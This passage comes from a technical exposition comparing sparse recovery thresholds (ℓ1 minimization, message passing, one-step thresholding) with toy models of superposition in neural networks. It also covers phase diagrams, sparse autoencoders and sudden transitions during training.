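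Column lengths give an example that we can calculate with the threshold formula. Making a column c times as long has the same effect on ℓ1 minimization as dividing the penalty on its entry by c, so τ in the formula becomes τ/c for that entry. For a Gaussian matrix with rescaled columns, N = 10,000, k = 50 and entries of either sign, the thresholds are:

| Column lengths | Measurements needed |
|---|---|
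| All equal | 354 |
| A random half of the columns twice as long as the rest | about 545 |
| Columns at the 50 nonzero positions twice as long as the rest | about 150 |
| Columns at the 50 nonzero positions half as long as the rest | about 895 |

Unequal column lengths change the threshold even when they are unrelated to x, which is why the theorems require entries of equal variance. When the lengths depend on which entries of x are nonzero, the same factor of two can reduce the number of measurements needed to less than half the usual number or raise it to two and a half times that number. If the columns for the zero entries become shorter still, the number needed falls towards k. A trained network's matrix is fitted to the vectors it will measure, and none of the universality theorems covers such a matrix.

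## How the threshold depends on the recovery method

The universality results change the matrix and keep ℓ1 minimization as the decoder. Changing the decoder instead moves the threshold much further. With a Gaussian matrix, N = 10,000 and k = 50, exact recovery of a typical vector takes roughly this many measurements:

| Method | Nonzero entries | Measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | normally distributed | 51 |
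| Message passing that knows the distribution | normally distributed | 170 |
| ℓ1 minimization | either sign | 354 |
| Message passing that knows the distribution | all equal to 1 | 270 |
| ℓ1 minimization with nonnegativity | nonnegative | 307 |
| One-step thresholding | all equal to 1 | 2,500 |

The values for ℓ1 minimization come from the formula for the Donoho–Tanner curve. The others are arithmetic, explained below.

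### The limit for any method

If computing time doesn't matter, a decoder can try every set of k positions and keep the one that fits y. With 2k measurements this works for every k-sparse vector, but k + 1 measurements are enough for almost every one.

To see why, suppose that m = k + 1 and that the sizes of the nonzero entries are random, for example normally distributed. The correct k columns of A span a k-dimensional subspace, and y is a random point in it. Any other k columns span a different k-dimensional subspace. The overlap of the two has a smaller dimension, so the chance that y lies in it is zero, and only the correct set fits. With m = k, every set of k columns fits, so the search cannot identify the correct one.

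The limit is therefore ρ = k/(k + 1), which approaches 1 for large k at every δ. By comparison, the Donoho–Tanner curve is at ρ = 0.189 when δ = 0.1. If all nonzero entries equal 1, one measurement is enough in theory, because no two subsets of normally distributed weights have the same sum. Recovering the entries this way would require unlimited precision as well as an exhaustive search.

### Message passing with a known distribution

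Approximate message passing has the same threshold as ℓ1 minimization if it removes noise by soft thresholding, which requires no knowledge of how large the entries are. If we know the distribution of the entries, we can do better by estimating each entry as its average value given its noisy observation, which minimizes the average squared error.

Let e(s²) be this error per entry when the noise has variance s². Each round of the algorithm changes the noise variance from s² to e(s²)/δ, so the noise shrinks to zero if e(s²) < δs² for every s². The threshold for δ is therefore the largest value of e(s²)/s².

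For density 0.005 and normally distributed nonzero entries, the largest value is about 0.017. This gives 170 measurements, less than half of the 354 for ℓ1 minimization. Unlike soft thresholding, the better rule leaves very large entries almost unchanged. If all nonzero entries equal 1, the gain is smaller, with about 270 measurements instead of 307.

Abbara and colleagues note that this threshold is always better than the Donoho–Tanner curve because the method uses more information. The threshold is the same for all matrices with independent, identically distributed entries of mean zero and the same variance. The transition in their experiments with random rows of a cosine table and N = 1,000 matched the Gaussian prediction. Between this threshold and the limit for exhaustive search, the measurements determine x, but the algorithm does not find it.

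### One-step thresholding

The toy model's decoder computes WᵀWx once and applies a cutoff to each entry. Suppose each feature is either 0 or 1, the entries of W are independent normal variables with variance 1/m, and all features have the same cutoff θ. The decoder recovers all of x if the entries of WᵀWx are above θ for every active feature and below θ for every inactive one.

*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact distribution of these readouts. Let h = Wx be the hidden vector and H = ‖h‖²/k, which is close to 1. The columns of inactive features are independent of h, so for a given h the readouts of these features are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance kH/m. The readouts of the active features add up to ‖h‖², so their average is exactly H. Their variance around H is almost the same as that of the inactive features' readouts.

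The interference thus has a standard deviation of about √(k/m). The largest of n independent standard normal variables is close to √(2 ln n) for large n. The largest inactive readout is therefore about √(k/m) · √(2 ln(N − k)), and the smallest active one about 1 − √(k/m) · √(2 ln k). A cutoff fits between them if

m > 2k (√ln(N − k) + √ln k)².

Li and colleagues prove that this threshold is sharp when k and N/k both grow. The probability of reading every feature correctly approaches 1 if the number of dimensions is above the threshold by any fixed percentage, and 0 if it is below by any fixed percentage. Replacing Wᵢ with another readout direction that depends only on Wᵢ does not help, because the expected number of errors below the threshold still grows without limit. Their proof uses special properties of the normal distribution, and they leave open whether other random matrices have the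 same threshold for reading every feature correctly.

For N = 10,000 and k = 50, the formula gives 2,512 dimensions. The best cutoff is about 0.6, slightly closer to the active readouts, because there are many more inactive features that could exceed it. A cutoff of 1/2 would raise the threshold to 8k ln(N − k), or about 3,680.

The formula √(2 ln n) overestimates the largest value at this size, so the threshold is only a rough guide to the success rate. According to actual normal tail probabilities, the decoder with the best fixed cutoff reads all 10,000 features correctly for about half of the inputs at m = 2,060, for 80 percent at 2,500 and for 90 percent at 2,800.

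Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proves a simpler guarantee that also covers entries of any size between −1 and 1. If the columns are random directions of length 1 and

m ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2N/η),

then all N readouts are within ε of the true values with probability at least 1 − η. With ε = 1/2 and η = 0.1, this requires about 4,880 dimensions, compared with the 2,800 that give 90 percent success for features of 0 or 1. In simulations with up to 4,096 features, Vompa found that a normal approximation predicted the failure rate well when failures were rare.

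In the running example, ℓ1 minimization needs about an eighth as many dimensions as one-step thresholding. Message passing begins with a similar thresholding step, but in later rounds it reduces the interference before thresholding again.

The size of the advantage depends on the sparsity. Li and colleagues point out that if ln k is negligible compared with ln N, both methods need about 2k ln N measurements. If k is a fixed share of N, ℓ1 minimization needs a fixed multiple of k measurements, while thresholding needs a number that grows like 8k ln k.

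Thresholding needs even more dimensions when features have graded values. In the toy model, active features are uniform between 0 and 1, so the smallest of 50 is typically about 0.02. Distinguishing it from the interference in thousands of inactive features would take a random W with more than 600,000 dimensions, far more than the number of features. ℓ1 minimization still needs only 307 measurements, because that number doesn't depend on the sizes of the entries.

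### Why thresholding has no fixed curve

When m and k grow in proportion to N, one-step thresholding has no counterpart to the Donoho–Tanner curve. With ρ fixed, the standard deviation of the interference stays at about √ρ as N grows. But the number of inactive features keeps growing, and each has the same small chance of exceeding any given level.

The exact distribution turns this into a proof. The smallest active readout is at most H, the average of the active ones. For the decoder to succeed, all N − k inactive readouts must therefore be below H. Given H, this has probability

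Φ(√(H/ρ))^(N−k).

Since H is close to 1, the number in parentheses stays below 1 by a fixed amount, and the power tends to zero for every positive ρ.

For example, let δ = 0.25 and ρ = 0.02, which corresponds to k = 50 and m = 2,500 when N = 10,000. With the best cutoff, the expected number of misread features is then about 0.22. If we enlarge the problem without changing δ and ρ, this number grows in proportion to N:

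| N | m | k | Expected errors | All features correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,500 | 50 | 0.22 | 80 percent |
| 100,000 | 25,000 | 500 | 2.2 | 11 percent |
| 1,000,000 | 250,000 | 5,000 | 22 | about 1 in 10¹⁰ |

With ℓ1 minimization, the same enlargement makes success more certain, because ρ = 0.02 is far below the curve.

The share of misread features stays at about 0.002 percent in all three cases, and it rises smoothly as ρ increases. One-step thresholding can therefore read almost every feature correctly and still make an error in almost every vector. Its sharp threshold for recovering whole vectors is at ρ = 1/(√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln(N − k)))², which slowly falls to zero as N grows.

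### Directions with less interference

These results are for random directions, and a better arrangement can reduce the interference. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, give a lower bound that applies to any linear readout, even one that doesn't use Wᵀ. Let G be a readout matrix that returns exactly 1 for each feature when only that feature is active. Then GW is an N × N matrix with ones on the diagonal. Its other entries are the interference between pairs of features, and their average square is at least

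(N − m) / (m(N − 1)).

This is because GW has rank at most m but a trace of N, so its squared entries sum to at least N²/m. The diagonal contributes N to this sum, so the squares of the other N(N − 1) entries sum to at least N²/m − N.

Tight frames reach this bound exactly if G = Wᵀ and the columns of W have length 1. The largest absolute overlap between two columns of W must be at least the square root of this bound. This minimum is called the Welch bound, and only equiangular tight frames reach it. The three colour directions form such a frame. With N = 3 and m = 2, the Welch bound is 1/2, and every pair of colours has an overlap of −1/2.

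For random columns, the average squared overlap is 1/m, so switching to a tight frame multiplies the variance of the interference by about 1 − m/N. If the interference is still close to normal, thresholding in the running example then needs about 2,000 dimensions instead of about 2,500. A random W can get the same benefit if the decoder replaces Wᵀ with the pseudoinverse of W, rescaled to return 1 for each feature. Borobia and colleagues found that this readout came within 0.05 percent of the bound for random matrices of seven shapes. The toy model cannot use this readout because it always decodes with Wᵀ.

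Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that the toy model can find the active features when W is nearly a tight frame and its columns have small overlaps. Each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The offset bᵢ subtracts the average interference and half of the squared length of Wᵢ. If W is a tight frame with columns of length 1 and largest overlap μ, the readout is positive for exactly the active features with probability at least 1 − ε, provided that

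k ≤ m · ( 1/(8 ln(2N/ε)) − μ/6 ), where k = pN.

If μ is much smaller than 1/ln N, this allows k to be of order m/ln N. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the running example with ε = 0.1, it would require about 5,700 dimensions even if a frame with the smallest possible overlap existed at that size.

### Reading every set of features

Ivanitskiy and colleagues also ask when the decoder works for every set of up to k active features. For this they found an exact criterion that applies to any W. The readout of an inactive feature i is largest when the k features with the greatest positive overlaps with Wᵢ are active. The readout of an active feature i is smallest when the k − 1 features with the most negative overlaps are also active. A suitable cutoff exists for feature i if and only if

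(sum of the k largest positive overlaps) + (sum of the k − 1 largest negative overlaps, in absolute value) < ‖Wᵢ‖².

If there are fewer overlaps of one sign than the sum requires, the missing terms count as zero. A computer can check the condition by sorting the overlaps of each feature. The corresponding condition for ℓ1 minimization, that the projected polytope keeps all its faces, is much harder to verify.

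In an equiangular tight frame with N > m + 1, every overlap is μ or −μ, so the left side is at most (2k − 1)μ. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that at least one feature has enough overlaps of both signs to reach this bound. The decoder therefore works for every set of k features exactly when (2k − 1)μ < 1. Since μ is close to 1/√m when N is much larger than m, the largest such k is about √m/2.

For the three colours, N = m + 1 and all the overlaps are negative. The criterion then becomes (k − 1)/2 < 1, so the decoder can identify any set of up to two colours.

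One of their examples shows that, in a favourable case, the decoder can recover more active features than the guarantee covers. An equiangular tight frame for 50 features in 25 dimensions has μ = 1/7, so recovery is guaranteed for every set of up to k = 3 active features. With the same frame, the decoder also correctly recovers a particular vector with six active features.

In the running example, a guarantee for every set of 50 features would require about 4,950 dimensions with an equiangular tight frame. A random W would need more than 80,000 dimensions, because the 50 largest of almost 10,000 random overlaps have a large sum. For random matrices in general, Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that k can be at most of order √m. ℓ1 minimization can guarantee recovery of every vector with 50 nonzero entries from only slightly more than 1,000 random measurements.

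Vompa cites a proof by Garg and colleagues that the number of dimensions must grow almost like k² if any linear decoder is to return accurate values for every k-sparse vector. With ℓ1 minimization, the number grows like k log(N/k), even when the method has to recover every k-sparse vector.

### One layer or many steps

The difference between one-step and iterative recovery methods also matters for sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to find features in trained networks. A sparse autoencoder takes a network layer's activity as input. Its encoder, usually a single linear map followed by a function such as ReLU, estimates how strongly each feature is active. Its decoder then rebuilds the input as a weighted sum of feature directions from a learned dictionary.

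O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that such an encoder cannot recover all k-sparse vectors exactly when k is at least 2, even if compressed sensing can. They call the difference between the encoder's estimate and the best possible sparse estimate the amortisation gap.

When features are nonnegative, a ReLU encoder cannot recover feature i exactly if the other features' directions span the whole space. Suppose it could, with output ReLU(g·h + b). When only features i and j are active, g·h + b must equal xᵢ for all positive xᵢ and xⱼ, so g must be perpendicular to Wⱼ. This holds for every other feature j, and since their directions span the space, g must be zero. The output is then constant, so it cannot equal xᵢ for every value of xᵢ.

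The argument concerns the values of the features. If features can only be 0 or 1, a single layer can still identify the active ones, given enough dimensions. *The Persian Rug* (Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger, 2024) likewise suggests more complex encoders when the values have to be precise.

The equal mixture of red and green shows how repetition helps. The one-step readout of (1/2, 1/2, 0) is (1/4, 1/4, 0). To improve this estimate, we subtract its hidden vector from h, multiply the remainder by Wᵀ, add the result to the estimate and apply ReLU again, which gives (3/8, 3/8, 0). The next round gives (7/16, 7/16, 0), and the error halves with each round. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) calls this effect explaining away. Once one feature accounts for part of the input, that part no longer counts as evidence for features with overlapping directions.

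O'Neill and colleagues compared encoders on artificial data with 16 features, 8 dimensions and 3 active features. When each method also had to learn the dictionary, the estimates from iterative sparse coding had a correlation with the true features more than 10 percent higher than those from a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder's one-layer encoder was at a greater disadvantage with 1,000 features, 200 dimensions and 20 active features. This fits the Donoho–Tanner curve, because the small problem has ρ = 0.375, just below the threshold of 0.386, while the large one has ρ = 0.1 and a threshold of 0.243, which gives iterative recovery a much larger margin.

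The advantage is less clear in real networks. O'Neill and colleagues also trained three methods on activity from GPT-2, a language model, and had another language model score how well it could explain the features they found. The iterative method and the sparse autoencoder both had median scores of about 0.6, while an encoder with one hidden layer reached 0.83. O'Neill and colleagues suspect they had not trained the iterative method well enough. Since nobody knows the true features of GPT-2, the scores measure only how easy the learned features are to explain.

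Iterative methods also depend on a good dictionary. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) tested an iterative solver on artificial data with new combinations of features. With the true dictionary, the solver's estimates correlated with the true features at 0.83 or higher at all sizes. The correlation for linear readouts fell below 0.1 with 10,000 features, even though they were trained on the true values. But when the solver used a dictionary learned by a sparse autoencoder, it did no better than the autoencoder's own encoder, because many of the learned directions were wrong. Compressed sensing avoids this problem because the matrix is known in advance.

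Learned directions can also be harder to read than random ones. Borobia and colleagues examined 40 matrices from published models, 24 of them dictionaries of sparse autoencoders. For each matrix, they calculated the number of active features at which at least one feature is certain to become unreadable by any linear rule with a cutoff. In all 40, this number was 4 to 40 features lower than for a random matrix of the same shape. This is a worst-case measure, so it does not show how often readouts fail on typical inputs.

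They also trained small networks with 50 to 400 dimensions, and the loss function had a large effect. With the fourth power of the error as the loss, every feature stayed readable with up to about 4 features active at the smallest width and 10 at the largest. With squared error, as in the toy model, at least one feature became unreadable as soon as two features could be active together. A single dropped feature is enough to cause this, since no decoder can read a feature whose column in W is zero.

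## Phase diagrams of toy models with two or three features

Elhage and colleagues fixed N and m, varied the density of the features and the importance of one of them, and asked which matrix W gives the lowest loss. A boundary in their phase diagrams is a line along which two different kinds of W both achieve the lowest loss. The lowest possible loss is continuous across the line, but the way the network stores its features changes abruptly. These boundaries therefore differ from the Donoho–Tanner curve, which separates success from failure.

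### Mapping the boundaries

The simplest diagram is for two features and one hidden dimension, so W is just two numbers. The first feature has importance 1, and the importance I of the second, "extra" feature runs from 0.1 to 10. Both features have the same density p, which runs from 1 down to 0.01. (The paper calls this sparsity, but at a sparsity of 1 every input would be zero, so the quantity is presumably density.) At each point, Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. They used the length and overlap of the extra feature to classify it as dropped, superposed or dedicated.

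When the features are dense, the network stores only the more important one. When they are sparse and similar in importance, it stores both in opposite directions. To explain the boundaries between these outcomes, Elhage and colleagues compared the losses of three simple solutions: W = (1, 0), which drops the extra feature, W = (0, 1), which drops the first one, and W = (1, −1), which superposes them. The resulting theoretical diagram has the same three regions as the diagram for trained networks.

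### Two features in one dimension

Elhage and colleagues give their formulas for these losses in a notebook that accompanies the paper. The derivation below starts from the definition of the loss instead.

If W = (1, 0), the network reproduces the first feature exactly. It reads the second as its average, p/2, so the loss is the variance of that feature times its importance. The average square of a feature is p/3, so dropping feature 2 costs

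I (p/3 − p²/4).

Dropping feature 1 costs the same without the factor I.

If W = (1, −1) and both offsets are zero, the readouts are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Errors occur only when both features are active. The larger one then comes out too small by the value of the smaller one, and the smaller one comes out as zero. Each error therefore equals the smaller of the two values, whose average square is 1/6. Both features are active with probability p², so superposition costs

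p² (1 + I)/6.

Comparing this with the cheaper way of dropping a feature gives the boundary. Superposition has the lowest loss of the three solutions if

p < 2I/(1 + 2.5I) for I ≤ 1, and p < 2/(2.5 + I) for I ≥ 1.

| Importance of the extra feature, I | Superposition is best below | Best solution above this density |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | p = 0.16 | drop the extra feature |
| 0.5 | p = 0.44 | drop the extra feature |
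| 1 | p = 0.57 | drop either feature |
| 2 | p = 0.44 | drop the first feature |
| 10 | p = 0.16 | drop the first feature |

The boundary peaks at I = 1 and p = 4/7, where all three regions meet. It is lower on both sides because superposition damages both features equally, which is a poor choice if one matters much more than the other.

The offset makes a considerable difference. The blog post *Superposition, Phase Diagrams, and Regularization* compares the same three solutions in a model without offsets. The model then always outputs zero for a dropped feature, which adds Ip/3 to the loss, so for I ≤ 1 the boundary rises to p = 2I/(1 + I). The post also adds a penalty on large weights. This disfavors superposition, which uses two nonzero weights instead of one. With a strong enough penalty, the network stores no features when they are very sparse.

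### Why the change is abrupt

At equal importance, the loss is p²/3 with superposition and p/3 − p²/4 when one feature is dropped. Both are smooth functions of p, and they cross at p = 4/7. The lowest loss follows the superposition curve up to the crossing and the other curve beyond it, so it has a kink there, with its slope falling from 0.38 to 0.05. Physicists call a change with such a kink first-order. In the best W, the length of the dropped feature jumps from 1 to 0 at the crossing.

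A sharp phase change can occur with just two features because the diagram shows which solution has the lowest average loss. Each solution's loss is averaged over all possible inputs, so it is an exact function of p. The lower of two smooth loss curves can have a kink where they cross, whatever the network size. The success rate of ℓ1 minimization, by contrast, jumps only in the limit of large N.

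However, the three simple solutions leave out other lengths and offsets. If the network can move between these solutions, a jump from one to another could become a gradual change. Whether it does depends on the features' importances.

Suppose the network drops feature 2, and we then give that feature a small weight −ε. To leading order, this lowers the loss on feature 2 by Iε²(p/3 − p²/4). It also interferes with feature 1 whenever feature 1 is active, which raises the loss by at least pε²(p/3 − p²/4). If I is less than the density p, any small step therefore raises the total loss. At I = 0.1, dropping the feature is a local minimum at every density above 0.1, but superposition has a lower loss at densities below 0.16. The best solution must therefore jump at the boundary, 0.16, whatever lengths and offsets we allow. The same argument works for every I below 0.4, because the boundary then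 lies at a density above I.

When the features are equally important, the change is gradual. If their directions are opposite, with squared length 1/2 and offsets of p/2, the loss before the ReLU is exactly p/3 − p²/4, the same as for dropping a feature. The ReLU then replaces negative readouts with zero, which can only reduce the loss, so superposition is better than dropping for all p < 1. At p = 4/7, where the simple solutions both have a loss of 0.109, a squared length of 0.8 and offsets of 0.18 reduce the loss to 0.094. At p = 0.4, the best symmetric pair has a squared length of about 1 and offsets of about 0.05, close to the simple superposition solution.

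Tom McGrath, a researcher at DeepMind, came to a similar conclusion in a comment published with the original paper. He reproduced the diagrams and solved the two-feature model without offsets exactly. He found that the best weights can move smoothly as the density changes near the point where the three regions meet, which explains why the diagram of trained networks is blurry there. He also found a solution left out of the original comparison. If both features are dense and important, the network stores them in the same direction, with weights of about 1/√2 each, and outputs their average for both. At equal importance and without offsets, the loss is p/3 − p²/4. The change from opposite directions to a shared one is again abrupt.

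### Three features in two dimensions

The second diagram is for three features in two dimensions, where the first two have importance 1 and the third is the extra one. Elhage and colleagues compared four solutions, two of which drop a feature and two of which put a pair in opposite directions. The losses follow from the two-feature case, because features in perpendicular directions do not interfere:

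| Solution | Extra feature | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the extra feature | dropped | I (p/3 − p²/4) |
| Pair the extra feature with another | superposed | p² (1 + I)/6 |
| Pair the other two | dedicated | p²/3 |
| Drop one of the other two | dedicated | p/3 − p²/4 |

For I < 1, the boundary between dropping and superposing the extra feature is the same as with two features. For I > 1, the extra feature has its own dimension at every density, and the other two change their arrangement at p = 4/7, regardless of I. Below that density, the extra feature switches from superposed to dedicated as its importance passes 1, because pairing the two least important features is always best.

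Elhage and colleagues left out the solution with all three features at 120 degrees to each other. With directions of length 1 and zero offsets, its loss at equal importance is 3p²/8 + p³/8. This is always more than the p²/3 loss from pairing two features and giving the third its own dimension, so including the 120-degree solution would not change the diagram at equal importance.

A third experiment shows loss curves crossing in trained networks. Elhage and colleagues stored five equally important features, with a density of 0.05, in two dimensions, where they formed a regular pentagon. When they lowered the density of one feature, the pentagon deformed smoothly, with the other four directions moving towards the rarer one. When that feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the network dropped it and arranged the other four in two opposite pairs. Because gradient descent often got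 stuck in the worse of the two arrangements, the researchers could trace both loss curves on either side of the change and confirm that they cross. For the same reason, it is important to train several networks at each point and compare their losses.

### Plateaus with many equal features

Elhage and colleagues trained networks with N = 400 equally important features and m = 30 dimensions, and varied the features' density. They estimated the number of stored features by adding up the squared lengths of all columns of W. Dividing m by this sum gives the number of dimensions per stored feature. As the features became sparser, this number fell unevenly, staying near 1 and then near 1/2 over wide ranges of density. N hardly mattered as long as it was much larger than m, and doubling m doubled the number of stored features.

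The plateau at 1/2 consists of opposite pairs, and the two-feature calculation suggests where it should begin. Using a dimension for a pair instead of a single feature removes the loss from dropping one feature, p/3 − p²/4, but adds an interference loss of p²/3. With the simple solutions, pairs therefore have lower loss when p is below 4/7, for any N and m.

To see what happens to individual features, Elhage and colleagues defined the dimensionality of feature i as

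Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²,

where the sum includes feature i itself. A dedicated feature of length 1 has Dᵢ = 1, and a feature in an opposite pair has Dᵢ = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In the trained networks, most features had one of a few values, each of which belongs to a regular shape:

| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Dimensionality of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
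| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Different shapes occupy perpendicular subspaces. For example, five features in three dimensions can form a triangle and a pair. Each feature in the triangle then has dimensionality 2/3 and each feature in the pair has 1/2, instead of 3/5 for all five.

Pairs remain the best arrangement over a wide range because their loss shrinks like p². Neighbouring directions in a pentagon have a positive overlap, so even a single active feature causes errors, and the loss shrinks only like p, to a total of about 0.08p for very sparse features. But two pairs in the same two dimensions leave out the fifth feature, which adds about p/3 to the loss, so the pentagon has the lower loss when features are sparse enough. Elhage and colleagues compare these arrangements, which are all forms of superposition, to the different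 crystal structures of ice. They also suspect that the regular shapes are partly a peculiarity of this toy model.

### Other versions of the model

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, studied a related model that they could solve exactly. The model is trained to compute a weighted sum of squared features, Σ vᵢxᵢ², using fewer squaring neurons than features. The weight vᵢ serves as the importance of feature i. They call the dimensionality Dᵢ the capacity of a feature, and treat training as dividing a limited total capacity among the features.

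If each increase in a feature's capacity helps less than the previous one, the best allocation spreads capacity until a further increase would be equally useful for every feature, and features share dimensions. If each increase helps more than the last, the best allocation gives every feature a capacity of 0 or 1, with no sharing. Which case applies depends on the kurtosis κ of the features, their average fourth power after scaling to mean 0 and variance 1. Sparse features have a high kurtosis because they are usually zero and occasionally large. Superposition requires κ > 3, and a normally distributed feature that is always active has exactly κ = 3.

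For six features in three dimensions, five of them with importance 1, their formulas imply that at κ = 9 the network drops the sixth feature if its importance is below 0.36, gives it a dimension of its own if its importance is above 1.82, and superposes it if its importance is between those values. The same three outcomes occur, but the feature's capacity rises continuously from 0 to 1 between the two boundaries instead of jumping. At κ = 3 or less, the capacity jumps from 0 to 1 when the importance passes 1. How abrupt a boundary is therefore depends on the activation function and the task as well as on sparsity. Guo and colleagues also describe the change as continuous for ReLU networks with thousands of features.

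*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) repeated the small diagrams and again found clear boundaries for ordinary networks. It also tested mixtures of experts, which consist of several small networks and a router that sends each input to one of them. With two or three experts, the transitions became more gradual, and the experts used less superposition. In some diagrams, all three outcomes appeared among networks at sparsities between about 0.48 and 0.7. The comparison kept the number of active dimensions fixed, so the mixtures of experts had more dimensions in total. With two features and two one-dimensional experts, for example, each feature can have its own dimension. Some of the difference may therefore come from the extra dimensions instead of the routing.

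### Sudden changes during training

The loss of a toy model often stays level during training and then drops suddenly as the directions rearrange. These drops happen at a fixed density, so they do not correspond to boundaries in the diagrams. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) compares them with a third kind of transition, which occurs as the number of training examples grows.

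They studied six features in two dimensions in the limit of extreme sparsity, where exactly one feature is active in each input. For this case they derived an exact formula for the loss and proved that several regular polygons are critical points, where the slope of the loss is zero in every direction. The pentagon, which leaves out one feature, has a loss of 0.069, and the hexagon has a loss of 0.048.

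Instead of training a single network, a Bayesian approach assigns a probability to every choice of weights and offsets, given n training examples. This distribution is the posterior. For large n, most of the probability lies near the solution with the smallest value of

nL + λ log n + constant,

where L is the loss. The local learning coefficient λ measures complexity, and for these two polygons it is half the number of parameters that the solution fixes. The hexagon fixes three more than the pentagon, namely the two weights and the offset of the sixth feature, so λ rises from 7 to 8.5. With few examples the posterior favours the simpler pentagon, and with many it favours the hexagon because of its lower loss. The theory predicts the switch at about 600 examples. When Chen and colleagues sampled from the posterior, they observed it between 600 and 700.

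Chen and colleagues then trained networks by stochastic gradient descent on 1,000 examples. The plateaus in the loss matched the known critical points, and the estimated λ rose at each sudden drop. One typical path led from a square, which stores four features, to a pentagon. But they never saw a network go from the pentagon to the hexagon, although that was the clearest transition in the posterior. Elhage and colleagues had also noted that their networks do not arrange six independent features as a hexagon. In the sparse limit the loss cannot explain this, because it is lower for the hexagon. Chen and colleagues think the transition to the hexagon may be possible but very unlikely at any given moment of training.

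A transition in the posterior therefore need not occur in training. Conversely, Chen and colleagues propose that every transition during training has a counterpart in the posterior. Their analysis supported this for all but two of the transitions they observed, and was inconclusive for those two. There is no general proof, because the theory of the posterior does not directly cover gradient descent. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that the theory is exact only for Bayesian learning.

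Later evidence on the role of complexity is mixed. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) reports that λ also rises in reinforcement learning as performance suddenly improves. *Dead-Direction Signatures* (2026) trained another toy model with six features in two dimensions, but with unequal importances and the Adam optimizer instead of plain gradient descent. The loss dropped at around step 250, and the estimated λ fell by a factor of 3.3. The two toy-model set-ups differ in too many ways to show which difference is responsible, but a sudden drop in the loss evidently does not always come with a higher estimate of λ.

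## The transition in toy models with thousands of features

When a network has two or three features, importance largely decides which one it drops. Guo and colleagues made all features equally important and, in their main experiments, equally frequent. Narrow networks still drop some features, but a network stores all of them once its number of dimensions exceeds a critical width m*.

### Stored and vanishing features

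The main example has N = 10,000 and k = 50. Active features take values between 0 and 2 instead of 0 and 1, which multiplies the loss by four but doesn't change the best W. Every direction starts random with length 1, and the network trains for 30,000 steps on newly drawn inputs. A narrow network therefore begins with all features stored and loses some during training.

After training, the lengths ‖Wᵢ‖ in a narrow network fall into two groups, one of order 1 and the other nearly zero, with little variation inside each group. The offsets bᵢ split in the same way. The features with lengths of order 1 are the stored ones, and their number grows with m until the network stores all of them. Guo and colleagues call the state partial representation when only some features are stored and full representation when all are. They define m* as the smallest m at which the distribution of lengths has a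 single peak.

To count the stored features, they use

r = (Σᵢ ‖Wᵢ‖²)² / Σᵢ ‖Wᵢ‖⁴.

If all nonzero directions have the same length, r is the number of nonzero directions. The fraction r/N is the order parameter, the quantity that distinguishes the two phases. It is below 1 when m is less than m*, and it reaches 1 at m* without a jump. As with ℓ1 minimization, the transition is strictly sharp only in a limit, here one where k and m are large and N is much larger.

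The network stores more than m features on both sides of the transition, so partial representation also involves superposition. At this density, storing two features as an opposite pair gives a much lower loss than dedicating a dimension to one and dropping the other, so the network never stops at m stored features. The ratio r/m is highest near the transition. At m = 350, for example, a network that stores all 10,000 features has about 29 per dimension.

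In the settings that Guo and colleagues tested, ten runs with different random seeds gave almost identical values of r/N, and training for 50,000 steps did not change the results.

### The loss from dropping or storing a feature

To explain the transition, Guo and colleagues assume that r features are stored with the same length and offset, and that the other directions are exactly zero. Let Q be the average square of an active feature's value, and V the variance of that value. For values uniform between 0 and 2, Q = 4/3 and V = 1/3.

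As in the small networks, dropping a feature adds its variance to the loss if the network outputs the feature's average. Here the variance is 4p/3 − p² at any m. In practice, the offset of a dropped feature usually ends up negative, where ReLU outputs zero and blocks the gradient. The loss is then only p² higher than if the network output the average.

A stored feature suffers from interference, which Guo and colleagues treat as normally distributed with mean zero and variance

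σ² = pr · Q · (r − m)/(m(r − 1)).

Here pr is the average number of active stored features. The last factor, which comes from the Welch bound, is the smallest average squared overlap that r directions can have. It is close to 1/m when r is much larger than m. To check this factor, Guo and colleagues trained networks whose directions all had to have the same length. The average squared overlap reached the minimum, so the directions formed a nearly tight frame.

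Most stored features are inactive at any moment, and a negative offset removes most of the interference in their outputs. If the offset is −βσ, an inactive feature has an average squared error of σ²h(β), where h(β) is the average squared excess of a standard normal variable over β. The same function appears in the formula for the ℓ1 threshold.

The offset also makes active features come out too small. A slightly longer direction corrects the error on average, but no single length suits every value. When σ is small, the combined loss of a stored feature is

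σ² · [ h(β) + p(1 + β²V/Q) ].

The first term falls roughly like exp(−β²/2), while the second grows with β². For very sparse features, the best compromise has β² close to 2 ln(1/p). The h(β) term is then relatively small, and the loss of a stored feature becomes

2V p² (r/m) ln(1/p).

### Deriving the critical width

Let f = r/N be the fraction of stored features. Adding the losses of stored and dropped features and dividing by N gives

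L(f) = f² · 2V (pk/m) ln(N/k) + (1 − f) · pQ.

The stored part contains f twice, because storing more features increases both the number of features with interference and the interference on each of them. The dropped part decreases in a straight line. Setting the derivative to zero gives

f = (m/k) · Q / (4V ln(N/k)).

This fraction reaches 1 at the critical width

m* = (4V/Q) · k ln(N/k).

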